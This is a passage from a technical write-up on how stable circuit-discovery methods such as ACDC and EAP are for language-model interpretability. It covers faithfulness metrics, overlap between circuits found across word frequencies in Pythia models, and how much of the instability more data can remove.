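Wu and colleagues also looked at why a circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly on individual prompts. Computing faithfulness involves dividing by how much the full model's answer changes between the two inputs, which is close to zero on some prompts. On one prompt, f was 0.267 away from its ideal value of 1 for a circuit of 31 edges but around 80 away for a larger one. If a researcher chose the circuit size by averaging this distance over 50 validation prompts, that prompt alone would add about 1.6 to the larger circuit's average. Averaging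 the answer gaps over all prompts before dividing would largely avoid the problem.

### Different circuits with the same function

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, for example by producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers built separate datasets of rare, medium, common and very common words, plus a control dataset that sampled words at their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each dataset on each of five Pythia models, with new words and sequences every time, which gave 75 circuits.

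The threshold τ was chosen for each model by trying 11 values on the control dataset, finding circuits on up to 256 training examples and scoring them on 225 validation examples. The same τ was then used for every dataset, so differences between the circuits could not come from separate tuning. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.

Repeated runs on the same kind of words gave circuits with a Jaccard index between 0.385 for the largest model and 0.795 for the smallest. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.385 means they share only 56% of their edges, even with 1,050 training examples per run. Circuits for different word frequencies overlapped slightly less, by 0.013 to 0.032, and this difference was statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher who looked only at the edges might have concluded that the models process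 rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues added the edges unique to one word frequency to the edges common to all five datasets. Depending on the model, the added edges improved accuracy on the other datasets 81% to 97% as much as on the dataset they came from. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges that most datasets shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that ACDC samples from a set of different circuits that do the same job.

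The tests can detect real differences. In small models trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both edges and function. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement matched the main result. But the conclusion covers word frequency, not phrasing, and circuits that ignore token positions could miss finer differences.

Wu and colleagues mainly compared edges, so their results do not establish whether circuits for different templates compute different things. However, they report one case in which an intervention from one prompt's circuit, meant to encourage plural verbs, made the model favour singular verbs on another prompt. Answering the question systematically would require a transfer test like the one Makou and colleagues used, in which each template's circuit has to perform the task on the other templates.

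### Which instability more data can remove

Sampling noise shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose the cut-off is 5% below an edge's true score, and the standard deviation of the edge's score across examples is as large as its mean, as is common with EAP. The average over 100 examples falls below the cut-off 31% of the time. With 1,000 examples this happens 6% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. The multiple-choice task in MIB has 110 training questions, so the selection of many borderline edges there must be close to random.

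If two edges carry the same signal and have equal true scores, and the circuit has room for only one, the choice between them is random at any sample size. More examples also cannot make a model use the same circuit for two templates, or show which configuration of the method is right.

| Source of instability | Does more data of the same kind remove it? | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Yes | A larger training set |
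| Noise in the approximate edge scores | Partly, if the errors differ between examples | A better scoring formula |
| Interchangeable edges | No | Keeping edges that most runs select |
| Different circuits for different templates | No | Separate circuits for each template, with transfer tests |
| Choice of method, counterfactual or threshold | No | Reporting results for several choices |

A researcher can estimate how much of the instability comes from sampling by extracting circuits from several independent datasets at each of several sizes, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. If the overlap between circuits rises towards 1 as the datasets grow, the instability was mostly sampling noise, but if it levels off well below 1, the rest comes from one of the other sources. The main experiments in all three resampling studies used one sample size per task, so they do not show how much of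 the measured instability more examples would remove.

Keeping only the edges that appear in most runs reduces both sampling noise and arbitrary choices between interchangeable edges. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this majority vote over three runs raised circuit accuracy by about five points. But if each run picks a different one of several interchangeable edges, the vote drops them all, even though the model needs one of them.
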